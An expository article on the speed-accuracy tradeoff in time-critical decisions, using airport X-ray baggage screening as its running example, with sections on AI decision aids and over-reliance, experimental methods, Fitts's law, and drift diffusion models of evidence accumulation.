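# Speed and accuracy in time-critical human decisions, and what changes when an AI decides alongside

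## Time-critical decisions and machines that help with them

A time-critical decision is a choice that loses its value if it comes too late. In airport baggage screening, for example, a security officer, called the screener, looks at an X-ray image of each bag and judges whether it contains a gun, a knife or a bomb. If something looks suspicious, a colleague opens the bag or swabs it for traces of explosive; otherwise, the bag goes on to its owner. Leone and Das (2010), in *Operating Characteristics of Passenger Screening Processes*, analysed records from 18 US checkpoints and found that screeners decided within ten seconds about 80% of the time. At the large airports, the average was seven seconds.

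Drivers, surgeons, reactor operators and air-defence crews make similar decisions, often with less time or more at stake. All of them face the speed-accuracy tradeoff, meaning that the same person makes more errors on the same task when deciding faster. Taking longer helps until it is too late to act. Engineers have responded by building machines that work on the problem alongside people. Airports, for example, now have software that examines X-ray images and marks anything resembling a weapon.

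### Time available and time needed

A judgement comes in time if the time needed to make and act on it is no longer than the time available. The time available runs from the first usable sign of an event to the last moment at which acting still helps. For a bag with a pistol in it, that is from when the image appears to when the owner picks up the bag and walks off towards the gates. The time needed is how long a decider takes to notice, decide and act at a stated accuracy. The definition has to include accuracy because anyone can answer in one second if the answer doesn't have to be right.

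Both intervals vary from case to case, which an average doesn't show. Suppose an airport ran its belt so that each image stayed up for ten seconds. A planner who knew only the seven-second average would think screeners had three seconds to spare. But in Leone and Das's figures, roughly one decision in five took longer than ten seconds, and the slowest at the large airports took two minutes. Those screeners had no time limit. With one, they would presumably have hurried and made more errors.

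Nuclear safety engineers face the same problem with higher stakes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, funded a national laboratory to study ways to estimate the probability that an operator needs more time for a task than the plant allows before harm follows. The laboratory's approach treats both the time needed and the time available as probability distributions, to account for slow crews and fast-moving accidents.

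A baggage screener can hold a bag back and keep looking, but the queue creates pressure to decide quickly. US checkpoints aimed for a wait of ten minutes or less, and peak waits at the largest airports averaged 14.6 minutes in the 2007 fiscal year. An air-defence crew can't give itself more time, because the speed of the incoming missile determines how long the crew has to decide.

### Misses, false alarms and late answers

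A screener can make two kinds of error, a miss (clearing a bag that holds a weapon) or a false alarm (stopping a harmless bag). Researchers usually report both the hit rate (the share of weapons found) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless bags stopped).

The costs are very unequal. A miss may have no consequence at all, or it may put a bomb on an aircraft; Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, points to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a reminder of what a mistake can lead to. A false alarm costs a few minutes. At the large airports that Leone and Das studied, a hand search took almost three and a half minutes on average. Small costs add up, though. Screeners there sent about 9% of items for a second inspection, and if every one of those had gone to a hand search, the searching would have come to some 18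 seconds for each item on the belt, against seven seconds of looking. (Some of those stops were surely justified. As Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, note, screeners reject many bags over liquids or electronics that the passenger should have taken out.)

Hardly any passenger carries a bomb, and people become less inclined to report something they almost never find. Screeners may therefore let doubtful bags through despite the consequences of missing a bomb. Buser had 71 professional screeners take an hour-long test twice, once with weapons in half the images and once with weapons in one in eight. When weapons were more common, the screeners found a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. Screeners also differ in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data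 for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 screeners for seven months at work. Individual alarm rates on bags without a test image ranged from zero to 19%.

Even at a well-run checkpoint, screeners miss a good deal. Buser and colleagues examined nearly 1,200 covert tests at one European airport, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the items. This figure is useful for judging any machine, because the alternative to an imperfect machine is a person who also misses things.

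Screeners who become more suspicious miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms. Having less time can increase both errors. Leone and Das describe a 2007 observational study in which screeners inspected laptops faster as the queue grew, detecting fewer threats and wrongly stopping more harmless items. In a four-month field study, however, Buser found that screeners with more images per minute decided faster and missed more test threats, but sent fewer bags to be searched. She interprets this to mean that busy screeners save effort by becoming less suspicious, while their ability to tell a weapon from a hair dryer stays about the same. The two studies used different airports and measures, but they show why the effect of speed should not be judged by the hit rate alone.

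A correct answer can also come too late. Once the time available has passed, delay is itself an error, and the kind of error depends on what happens to a bag when nobody has decided. If the belt carries the bag on to its owner, a late answer about a weapon amounts to a miss. If the belt sends every undecided bag to the search table, the weapon is still found, but harmless bags pile up there too. Leone and Das expected a time limit to have a similar effect, with a dramatic rise in second inspections. If the belt waits for a decision, no bag gets through unchecked, but people in the queue wait longer.

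Accuracy on a timed task is hard to interpret without knowing how late answers are scored. Suppose a screener is tested on 100 weapons with a ten-second limit, and finds 80 in time and 10 after the limit but never finds the rest. The screener's accuracy is 90% if the limit is ignored, 89% if late answers are excluded, and 80% if they count as misses. In airport tests that use projected threats, the X-ray system inserts stored images of weapons into pictures of real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger report that a find in these tests counts as a hit only if it comes within a set time.

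Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing hits and false alarms, is of limited use here. Schwaninger and Wales point out in *One year later* that it assumes everyone looks for the same fixed time. It can distinguish a sharp-eyed screener from a merely suspicious one, but it doesn't account for how long a sharp-eyed screener takes.

### Machines that advise and machines that act

A decision aid is a machine that gives a person an answer or a warning but leaves the action to them. Frankfurt Airport uses one daily. According to *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, a press release from the airport's operator, Fraport, AI software on more than 50 scanners automatically detects prohibited items in carry-on bags, and security staff make the final decision about each.

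A co-system goes further by working on the same decision in parallel with the person, and it may also be able to act. The term comes from *Dilemma Model of Cooperative Guidance and Control* (Flemisch, Preutenborbeck and colleagues, 2024), a short paper from a NATO research group on human control over AI. The paper is mainly about defence against very fast weapons, where a crew may have to choose between acting before it is sure and becoming sure too late. Flemisch and colleagues call this the speed-certainty dilemma. At the airport, a co-system would be software that reads the image at the same time as the screener and can divert the bag to the search table by itself.

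Some airports may soon hand over more of the decision than that. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reported that one such product now has European approval for "alarm-only" screening, in which officers no longer routinely review every image and instead examine a bag when the software raises an alarm. For a bag without an alarm, the software in effect makes the decision alone.

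The best-known names for the parts of a decision that a machine can take over come from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied fighter combat and described decisions as a loop of four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. A screener observes the image, orients by working out that the dark shape is a hair dryer, decides that the bag is harmless and acts by letting it through. Blaha says in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* that the loop does not deal explicitly with tempo, so it labels the stages of a decision but does not predict how long any of them will take.

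Machines that help baggage screeners differ in how much of the task they take over. A coloured frame around a suspicious shape helps the screener to orient. A message that the bag needs searching supplies a decision, which the screener may accept or reject. An automatic diverter acts by redirecting the bag, and after that the screener can only notice if it was wrong.

### Reliability and reliance

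The reliability of a machine is the share of cases in which its answer is correct. This number can be very misleading when the event is rare. If ten of 100,000 airport bags contain a weapon, a program that finds nine of the weapons and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless bags is right about 95% of the time. A program that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time but finds no weapons. The first program raises about 5,000 alarms, of which nine are real, so a screener who checks them all will open more than 550 bags for each weapon found. Judging a machine therefore requires separate hit and false alarm rates, just as judging a person does.

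Public figures of this kind are scarce. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) describes makers' claims as hard to verify independently so far. It identifies a shortage of training images as the main obstacle to progress, especially for small gun parts, which are rarely found in luggage. Official testing does exist, and in April 2026 the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) listed systems from two software developers as having met its first standard for automatic detection. The list gives the standard and the exact equipment but no detection rates.

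Reliance means acting on the machine's answer. This is not wrong in itself, since a machine that nobody relied on would change nothing. Over-reliance is following the machine when it is wrong. In the example, the program fails to mark the tenth weapon. A screener working alone might have noticed the barrel, but with the software running, the same screener sees an image without a frame, takes this as a sign that the bag is harmless, and lets it through. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a correct alarm, which is understandable after several hundred false ones.

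Time pressure makes over-reliance hard to avoid. A screener can guard against the machine's errors by inspecting the whole image before accepting its answer, but the decision then takes about as long as it would without the machine, or longer. The machine saves time largely because the screener spends less time looking. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) warn in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* that time pressure can lead people to rely on decision support inappropriately. If they are right, people rely on the machine least carefully in the urgent situations it was bought for.

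### Along the old curve or off it

A person's speed-accuracy tradeoff curve shows the accuracy they reach at each decision time, for a fixed task and level of skill. With this curve, we can ask precisely what a machine contributes, by asking whether it moves the person along the curve or allows combinations of speed and accuracy that the person could not reach alone.

Some invented numbers show why the two are easy to confuse. A screener working alone finds 65% of weapons when she takes three seconds per bag, 80% when she takes seven and 85% when she takes twelve, with false alarms held constant. She normally takes seven seconds. After the airport installs a decision aid, she takes three.

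Suppose an airport screener working alone finds 80% of weapons in ten seconds and 65% in three, and that with an aid she takes three seconds. If she finds 65% with the aid, it has only made her hurry. If she still finds 80%, she is faster without being less accurate, which she could not manage alone. If she finds 72%, a before-and-after comparison will show that she became faster and less accurate, as if she had simply hurried, even though she is more accurate than she could be alone at that speed. The airport may still be worse off if it needed the 80% and could have given her the other seven seconds. To tell a real gain from mere hurry, somebody has to measure how well she does alone in three seconds.

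## How speed and accuracy trade off in judgement and movement

To find out how accurately a screener working alone can judge bags in three seconds, an airport has to make her decide in three seconds. Counting her misses on past bags that she happened to decide in three seconds would overstate her accuracy, because those bags will mostly be easy ones. She could quite possibly even look more accurate at three seconds than at ten.

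The speed-accuracy tradeoff describes how one person's accuracy on one task changes with their pace, so only the pace must change between measurements. Training may make the person more accurate at the same pace, and harder images will make them less accurate.

### Skilled people and hard images

Skilled people are often both faster and more accurate than beginners. People also take longer on hard images than on easy ones and still get more of them wrong. Both patterns are compatible with the tradeoff, but either can hide it when all the data are pooled. In this invented example, two screeners each look at 200 images containing weapons, and their false alarm rates stay the same throughout.

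| Screener | Instruction | Time per image | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Hurry | 3 s | 85 of 100 |
| Experienced | Take your time | 5 s | 92 of 100 |
| Trainee | Hurry | 7 s | 65 of 100 |
| Trainee | Take your time | 10 s | 76 of 100 |

Both screeners find more weapons when they take longer. Suppose a manager pools all 400 images and compares the faster half with the slower half. The hit rate is 88.5% in the faster half and 70.5% in the slower half, so longer inspections appear to reduce accuracy. If the manager then tells everyone to speed up, both screeners will find fewer weapons.

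The same thing can happen with a single screener, if "experienced" in the table stands for a nearly empty bag and "trainee" for a crammed one. She does better with more time on both kinds of bag, but her slow answers are still wrong most often.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) uses the speed-accuracy tradeoff as one of its examples. Faster people are generally also more accurate, and both speed and accuracy are associated with general mental ability, but each person becomes less accurate when they speed up.

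Comparisons between people don't always give that result. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, a study of people deciding in pairs, participants who took longer over their individual decisions were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. Although this resembles the tradeoff, it doesn't show how hurrying would affect a slow participant's accuracy, because people differ in ability as well as caution.

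### Making people change pace

Heitz (2014), in the review *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first study of the tradeoff in choices to a 1911 experiment by Henmon. Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, had them press a button to say which was longer (or shorter), and grouped the answers by how long each had taken. Accuracy varied with response time in an orderly way.

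But Heitz used a simulation to show that sorting doesn't reliably recover the tradeoff curve. The simulation generated answers under three deadlines, with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, so a tradeoff between deadlines was built in. Within any one deadline, slower answers could be more accurate, less accurate or neither, depending on whether errors tended to come sooner or later than correct answers. The two methods agree in some real experiments, but Heitz thinks they disagree more often.

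So researchers have the same person work at several paces and compare the averages. The simplest way is to tell people to be fast in one block of trials and careful in the next. (Most experiments ask for both at once, and in 1961 the psychologist Ward Edwards joked that a computer would reject such a problem as insoluble.) But people differ in what they take "fast" to mean, and over a block they tend to slide back towards their usual pace. Heitz also thinks people struggle to keep more than three such settings apart, and three are enough for a rough comparison but few for drawing a curve.

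Payoffs can specify the balance between speed and accuracy more exactly than instructions. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who also studied movement, published a points scheme in 1966. A correct answer within a set time earned one point, and a slow wrong answer lost one. When Fitts wanted accuracy, a fast error lost half a point and a slow correct answer lost a tenth. When he wanted speed, he swapped those two penalties. People adjusted to the points even without being told to hurry or take care. However, they need time to learn the scheme, and it works only if the experimenter sets a sensible time limit. If nearly everyone answers within the limit, the penalty for slowness has no effect.

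The deadline method uses a time limit without points. Everyone gets, say, half a second per answer for a whole block, and a tone or message tells them when they were too late. Very short deadlines make people guess, while very long ones have little effect. If everyone goes through the deadlines in the same order, the effects of practice get mixed up with those of time pressure. Because people know the limit in advance and can prepare for it, a deadline imitates a checkpoint with a fixed belt speed fairly well, but it is a poor way to measure how much a person has worked out by a given moment.

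The response-signal method is better for that. The person sees the image but has to wait for a tone, then answer almost at once. Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014), in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, describe a typical window of up to 300 milliseconds after the tone. Experimenters usually discard answers outside it. Since the delay before the tone varies unpredictably, the person can't decide beforehand to be hasty or careful. An early tone forces her to answer from what she has seen so far. If the tone comes late, she may have made up her mind long before it, and the recorded time then overstates how long she needed. Listening for the tone is also a small extra task.

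In *Investigating the speed-accuracy trade-off*, Dambacher and Hubner compared two methods, deadlines and response signals, and got clear tradeoff curves from both. Heitz describes the agreement between the methods as surprisingly good, although people did somewhat worse overall with response signals. A researcher who used a response signal to test screeners working alone, but a deadline to test screeners using software, could mistake that difference for a benefit of the software.

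One compromise deals with the waiting by letting people answer whenever they like, but interrupting them on some trials with a signal to answer immediately. Because they can't tell which trials these will be, they work normally until the signal comes. Heitz considers this better than the plain response-signal method in many ways, but people need training to react promptly to a signal they hear only occasionally.

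All these methods take a lot of work. Describing the curve mathematically requires at least three deadlines, and five to eight are common. Each deadline needs enough trials to give a stable error rate. This is presumably one reason why people so often compare averages at a single pace instead.

### An experiment with letters

*The time-course of distractor-based activation modulates effects of speed-accuracy tradeoffs* (Mittelstädt, Miller and colleagues, 2021) combined instructions with deadlines. In the experiments, 32 people pressed one key for the letter H and another for S. In some blocks the letter appeared to the left or right of the screen's centre, and people had to ignore its position. In others it appeared in the middle of a row of letters, and people had to ignore its neighbours. These distractions could agree with the right answer or conflict with it, as when an S appeared among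 Hs.

Each person did 28 blocks of 32 trials, alternating between speed and accuracy. In the speed blocks, the experimenters told people to worry less about errors, and a "too slow" message followed any answer that took more than half a second. In the accuracy blocks, the limit was two and a half seconds, and a longer warning in red followed any error.

People averaged 390 milliseconds in the speed blocks and got 16.4% of the answers wrong. In the accuracy blocks they took 77 milliseconds longer, averaging 467, and got 4.0% wrong, a drop of about three-quarters in the error rate.

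In the same experiment, people were slower (444 milliseconds against 413) and made more errors (14.6% against 5.9%) when the distraction conflicted with the right answer. Hurrying raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points on these conflicting trials, but by only about seven on the others. An average over all trials would therefore understate how much hurrying increases errors when the evidence is misleading, as it can be for someone who has to tell a pistol from a hair dryer.

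### The shape of the curve

With enough different paces, researchers can fit a formula to the curve. The usual one comes from Wayne Wickelgren, an American psychologist, who published it in 1977:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t−δ))) for t > δ, and d′(t) = 0 before that.

Here t is the time from when the image appears to when the screener answers, and d′ ("d-prime") measures how well she can tell the two kinds of image apart. Researchers calculate d′ by converting the hit rate and the false alarm rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracting the second from the first. A screener who is guessing has a d′ of 0. If half the images contain weapons and she leans towards neither answer, a d′ of 1 means she is right 69% of the time, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%.

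The other three symbols describe the person and the task. δ (delta) is when accuracy first rises above chance, which takes time because her eyes and brain must first register the image. λ (lambda) is the ceiling, the d′ she approaches with unlimited time. β (beta) is how quickly d′ rises toward that ceiling.

Take λ = 3, β = 2 per second and δ = 0.3 seconds. After one second, she has had 0.7 seconds of useful time. Multiplying that by β gives 1.4, e^(−1.4) is about 0.25, and 3 × 0.75 comes to about 2.3. The other times work the same way:

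| Time | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.0 | 69% |
| 1.0 s | 2.3 | 87% |
| 1.5 s | 2.7 | 91% |
| 2.0 s | 2.9 | 93% |

In the first half-second, her accuracy rises from 50% to 69%, even though she can use only the last 0.2 seconds of it. The next half-second adds 18 percentage points, and the last half-second adds one or two. How much accuracy a person loses by deciding half a second sooner therefore depends on how long they normally take. If she normally takes two seconds, she loses little accuracy, but if she normally takes one, she will make more than twice as many errors.

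The formula also separates different ways of being better at a task, which a single average would mix up. In a 2007 experiment described in Heitz's review, Heitz and Engle compared people with high and low working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Both groups had to pick out a letter among conflicting neighbours, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both started at about chance and seemed to reach about the same ceiling, but accuracy rose faster in the high-capacity group as deadlines lengthened. If the experimenters had used only very long deadlines, they would have found no difference between the groups.

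Alcohol has a similar effect. In the studies that Heitz reviews, the more people had drunk, the more slowly their accuracy rose with time. A drunk person who takes as long as a sober one will therefore do worse, so carelessness alone can't explain the difference. Older adults tend to be more cautious, which moves them further along their curve, but there is also evidence that they process information less efficiently, which would lower the curve itself.

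Ivanoff and colleagues quote Wickelgren as writing that "no one knows the correct mathematical form" of the tradeoff, and they point out that real accuracy sometimes rises more gently at the start than the formula allows. Averaging across people can also distort the curve's shape. If one screener starts to see something at 0.2 seconds and another at 0.4, their average curve will start more gently than either of their own. *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, a study of reading, fitted a separate curve to each participant to limit this problem.

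An older formula puts no ceiling on accuracy. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, found that the logarithm of the odds of being right rose in a straight line with response time, so each equal increase in time multiplies the odds by the same factor. In the letter experiment, the odds went from about 5 to 1 up to 24 to 1 in 77 milliseconds. If Pew's line held there, another 77 milliseconds would bring the error rate below 1%. The two formulas are hard to tell apart over a short range of response times, but over a long range the ceiling seems more realistic for baggage screening, because a knife lying edge-on beneath a laptop may be invisible however long anyone looks.

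### When people set their own pace

Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose for themselves when to stop thinking. For *Speed accuracy tradeoff?* (2020), Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues collected 29 datasets from cognitive tasks in which no experimenter had manipulated time pressure. In many of the datasets, people were no more likely to be right when they spent a little longer than usual. The main exception was very quick answers, where taking a little longer tended to go with greater accuracy. The published version, *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?* (2022), adds that response time is typically a weak predictor of whether an answer is right.

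Domingue and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff may be of limited use for understanding behaviour outside experiments. That seems right if the aim is to predict which of a person's answers are correct from how long they took. But the same study found that time limits consistently reduced accuracy, so its conclusion doesn't imply that people can hurry without making more mistakes. The two results are compatible. People who set their own pace often answer when a little more time would barely improve their accuracy, and when they take much longer, it is often because they find the question hard. A time limit makes them answer earlier, while accuracy is still rising steeply with time.

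At a checkpoint, then, telling an unhurried screener to spend another second on every bag might not improve her accuracy, while giving her three seconds less could reduce it substantially.

### Aimed movement

Acting on a decision adds to the total time needed. The screener has to press a key, and a driver has to move a foot to the brake. Movement also has its own speed-accuracy tradeoff, because people who move faster land further from their target.

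Psychologists measured this tradeoff before they measured the one in choices. In 1899 Robert Woodworth, an American psychologist, had people draw pencil strokes back and forth in time with a metronome, trying to make each stroke the right length. With their eyes open, they were accurate at slow tempos and got worse as the metronome sped up. With their eyes shut, they were about equally inaccurate at every tempo. The difference disappeared at around 140 strokes a minute, when each stroke took a little under half a second. At that speed people apparently had no time to use what they saw. (Later experimenters found that people can use vision faster than this, within about a quarter of a second.)

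Woodworth concluded that an aimed movement has two phases. The "initial adjustment" carries the hand most of the way, and "current control" brings it onto the target. A later study, *Submovement control processes in discrete aiming as a function of space-time constraints*, uses Woodworth's names for these phases.

Half a century later, Fitts put numbers on the cost of a small target. In an experiment that he published in 1954, people tapped back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, as fast as they could without missing. The plates were between a quarter of an inch and two inches wide and between two and sixteen inches apart. Fitts found that the average time for one movement, MT, followed a simple rule:

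MT = a + b·log₂(2D/W)

D is the distance to the middle of the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm gives the difficulty of the movement in bits, and it rises by one when the distance doubles or the width halves. The constants a and b depend on the person and the equipment, and b is the extra time each bit adds. W sets the accuracy required, since a narrower target requires a more precise movement.

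Distance and width affect movement time only through their ratio. In Fitts's experiment, a quarter-inch plate two inches away and a two-inch plate sixteen inches away both had a difficulty of four bits, and people took 0.39 seconds for each. The other two four-bit combinations took 0.37 and 0.36 seconds.

For these data, a is about 0.013 seconds and b about 0.095 seconds per bit. Suppose a screener's "stop" key is 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres from her hand. Then 2D/W is 16, the difficulty is four bits, and the movement takes about 0.39 seconds. If the key were twice as wide, or half as far away, it would take about 0.30 seconds. If she has to touch a suspicious shape 1 centimetre wide on a screen 32 centimetres away, the difficulty is six bits and the movement takes about 0.58 seconds. These estimates come from practised tappers who already knew where to go, so a real screener would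 probably be slower.

The rule describes movements that are as fast as possible for a given target, when there is time to correct the aim on the way. It works less well for very easy targets. At a difficulty of one bit, the fitted line gives 0.11 seconds, but Fitts's participants took 0.18.

Richard Schmidt and colleagues studied movements that were too quick for much correction. In 1979 they had people aim a stylus at a target 10 to 30 centimetres away and take a prescribed time to get there, between 140 and 200 milliseconds. Here the experimenters fixed the time and measured how widely the landing points scattered. The scatter, Wₑ, rose roughly in proportion to average speed:

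Wₑ ≈ k·D/MT

A hand that covers 20 centimetres in 200 milliseconds moves at 100 centimetres a second. Cutting the time to 140 milliseconds raises the speed to 143 centimetres a second and increases the scatter in where the hand lands by about 43%. Schmidt and colleagues attributed this to the muscles, whose force varies more when they push harder. Their relation applies when someone slaps at an emergency stop button with no time to adjust, and Fitts's law applies when the person has to hit the button and will take as long as that requires.

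David Meyer and colleagues connected the two in 1988. In their account, a person makes a fast movement towards the target and, if it misses, a second, smaller one to correct it. Each of these submovements has the scatter that Schmidt found. A faster first movement tends to leave a larger error to correct, so Meyer and colleagues proposed that people divide the time between the submovements to make the total as short as possible.

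In a simplified calculation, a first movement lasting T₁ seconds misses by about k·D/T₁. The second movement covers that gap in T₂ seconds and misses by about k²·D/(T₁·T₂). For this second error to be no larger than W, T₁·T₂ must be at least k²·D/W. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the reach is fastest when each movement takes k·√(D/W) seconds, for a total of 2k·√(D/W).

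That is a square root, where Fitts had a logarithm, but the two curves are hard to tell apart over the range of most experiments. If people can correct more than once, and always use the number of movements that takes the least time, the total time grows approximately with the logarithm of D/W, as in Fitts's law. For a target 16 times as far away as it is wide, the same reasoning gives a total of 16k seconds with one movement, 8k with two and about 7.6k with three, so the second correction hardly helps.

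More recent experiments have made the division between launch and correction less sharp. *Two types of current control* supports Woodworth's two phases but concludes that people can already regulate the first one while it is under way. *The Multiple Process Model of Goal-Directed Reaching Revisited* likewise describes the opening movement as less ballistic, or less fixed once launched, than researchers used to think. An operator who reaches for the wrong button may therefore still have some chance to change course on the way, but that chance shrinks as the hand moves faster.

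## Why the tradeoff exists: evidence, thresholds and deadlines

A security screener's single glance at an X-ray image is unreliable, because the same dark shape can look like a pistol one moment and a hair dryer the next. Combining several glances is more reliable because their errors partly cancel out, but each glance takes time. The tradeoff between speed and accuracy arises because the screener has to choose when to stop looking.

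The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for when to stop gathering evidence during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to test munitions without using up more than necessary. Suppose a gun and a hair dryer are equally likely at first, and each glance at a shape gives the impression "gun" 60% of the time if it is a gun and 40% of the time if it is a hair dryer. Each "gun" impression then multiplies the odds of a gun by 1.5, and each "hair dryer" impression divides them by 1.5. Opposite impressions cancel, so the screener only needs to track which answer is ahead and by how many impressions. Under Wald's rule, she keeps looking until the lead reaches a threshold, the amount of evidence she requires before committing to an answer.

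With a threshold of three, the odds that she is right when she stops are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is an accuracy of 77%. She needs about eight glances on average. A threshold of six raises the odds to 11 to 1 and her accuracy to 92%, but takes about 25 glances.

If she took the same number of glances at every image instead, she would need nearly 50 to be right 92% of the time. Wald's test saves time by stopping early whenever the first impressions agree. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) describes it as needing the fewest samples of any procedure for a given average accuracy. Even this ideal procedure makes more errors when it is set to stop sooner, so human weakness can't fully explain the tradeoff.

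### The drift diffusion model

Eyes take in information continuously, not in separate glances. As the glances in Wald's test get shorter and more frequent, with less information in each, the test turns into the drift diffusion model. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced this model in 1978 to explain how people recognise things they have seen before, and psychologists have since applied it to many kinds of quick choices between two answers.

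The model keeps a running balance of evidence, x. It starts at zero and changes in each short interval dt by

dx = v·dt + s·dW

Here v is the evidence rate, or how fast useful evidence for an answer builds up. The term dW is random noise and s is its strength. When the image contains a weapon, x drifts upwards on average, and when it doesn't, x drifts downwards at the same rate. The screener answers "weapon" if x reaches a and "harmless" if it reaches −a. Noise sometimes carries x to the wrong threshold, more often when the thresholds are close to the starting point.

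Suppose x has just reached a after t seconds. For a weapon, x would on average have got to vt by then, and for a harmless bag to −vt, with the same random spread around each. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at a gives odds of e^(2va/s²) that there is a weapon. The time t cancels out of this comparison. The error rate follows directly from the odds:

error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2va/s²))

The average time is nearly as easy. Since x finishes at a when the screener is right and at −a when she is wrong, its average finishing point is a multiplied by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That difference equals tanh(va/s²), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. As x moves v units per second on average, the time it takes is

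mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(va/s²)

With v and s both set to 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 73% and a mean decision time of 0.23 seconds. A threshold of 1 gives 88% in 0.76 seconds, and one of 1.5 gives 95% in 1.36 seconds. The first increase in the threshold adds about half a second and 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the second adds slightly more time but only seven points. Experimenters find the same flattening when they measure tradeoff curves. The full response time also includes the time for seeing the image and pressing the key, which the model treats as a separate delay.

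Doubling the evidence rate, unlike moving the threshold, improves both speed and accuracy. With v at 2 and the threshold still at 1, accuracy rises from 88% to 98% and the mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.48 seconds. Training or a clearer image could raise the rate, and so could a machine's advice if it gave her useful evidence she would otherwise have had to find herself.

The starting point can move too. A screener who hardly ever sees a weapon may begin with x already closer to "harmless". *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives the formula for this case. If she starts at −0.2 instead of zero, with the thresholds still at 1 and −1, her hit rate drops from 88% to 81% and her false alarm rate from 12% to 7%. Because the thresholds stay the same, the model can distinguish a screener who has become less suspicious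 from one who has become less careful, which a checkpoint manager might easily confuse.

### Where the simple model falls short

In the simplest version of the model, t cancels out, so fast and slow answers are equally accurate and errors take as long as correct answers. Real people don't behave this way. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, had 20 people each judge the tilt of a striped patch 5,000 times, at five levels of time pressure. On average, errors came 38 milliseconds sooner than correct answers when people were hurrying, and 51 milliseconds later when there was no time pressure.

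Ratcliff and others dealt with such differences by letting the model vary from trial to trial. If the evidence rate varies, the hard images take longer and produce more errors, so slow answers are less accurate even though the threshold never moves. If the starting point varies, x sometimes begins close to the wrong threshold and reaches it quickly, which produces fast errors. The full model has seven adjustable quantities, and Rafiei and Rahnev found that it still fitted their data imperfectly even when they let all seven change with time pressure.

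The patch in this experiment was on the screen for only 33 milliseconds, yet people who took longer to answer were more accurate. The "evidence" that builds up must therefore include information the brain keeps extracting from an image after it disappears.

A simpler related model, the linear ballistic accumulator, leaves out the moment-to-moment noise. Each possible answer has its own counter, which rises in a straight line, and the first counter to reach the threshold determines the choice. Each counter's starting point and speed vary randomly from one decision to the next. If the counter for the right answer starts at 0 and rises by 2 units per second, while the counter for the wrong answer starts at 0.3 and rises by 1.5, a threshold of 1 produces the wrong answer, because its counter arrives after 0.47 seconds and the other after 0.50. With a threshold of 2, the counter for the right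 answer arrives first by more than a tenth of a second. A low threshold causes errors here because it gives the faster counter too little time to make up for its lower starting point.

The two models describe quite different decision processes, but both explain the tradeoff by a threshold that people can raise or lower. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues compared six models of choices between two answers and proved that all but one can be reduced to drift diffusion.

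### The best threshold

In the laboratory, researchers usually use the reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time, to judge how high the threshold should be. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* (Evans, Bennett and Brown, 2018) calculates this rate by dividing accuracy by the average total time per decision, including the wait before the next decision and any extra delay after an error.

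The table shows the reward rate for the three thresholds above, again with v and s at 1. "Fixed time" is the part of each cycle not spent deciding. In the last column, each error cancels one correct answer.

| Threshold | Fixed time 0.5 s | Fixed time 3 s | Fixed time 3 s, errors penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.226 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.234 | 0.202 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.219 | 0.208 |

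When the next decision comes almost immediately, the lowest of these thresholds does best by a wide margin, because an error does little harm and a new chance is half a second away. With three seconds between decisions, the middle threshold does best, because another half-second of thought adds little to a cycle that is already long. Penalising errors makes the highest threshold the best of the three. At a checkpoint, where a missed bomb is far worse than a lost point, the best threshold would be higher still.

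The best time to spend on a decision also depends on how difficult the evidence is. Karşılar and colleagues note that someone who wants the highest reward rate should decide quickly when the evidence is very strong, because a little is enough, and also when there is no evidence, because waiting won't help. They should deliberate longest in between, where accuracy is roughly 80%. Even there, in the simple model without penalties, the best average decision time is only about a fifth of the fixed time.

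### How close people come

Most early experiments found that people were too cautious by this standard. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested the idea directly in *Do humans produce the speed-accuracy tradeoff that maximizes reward rate?* According to Evans and colleagues' summary of that study, about 30% of participants came close to the best threshold and the others set theirs too high.

Caution is partly sensible for someone who doesn't know exactly which threshold is best. With three seconds of fixed time, the reward rate peaks at a threshold of about 0.85. Setting it 0.5 too high loses about 5% of the reward, while setting it 0.5 too low loses about 9%. People may also dislike being wrong, regardless of how points are awarded.

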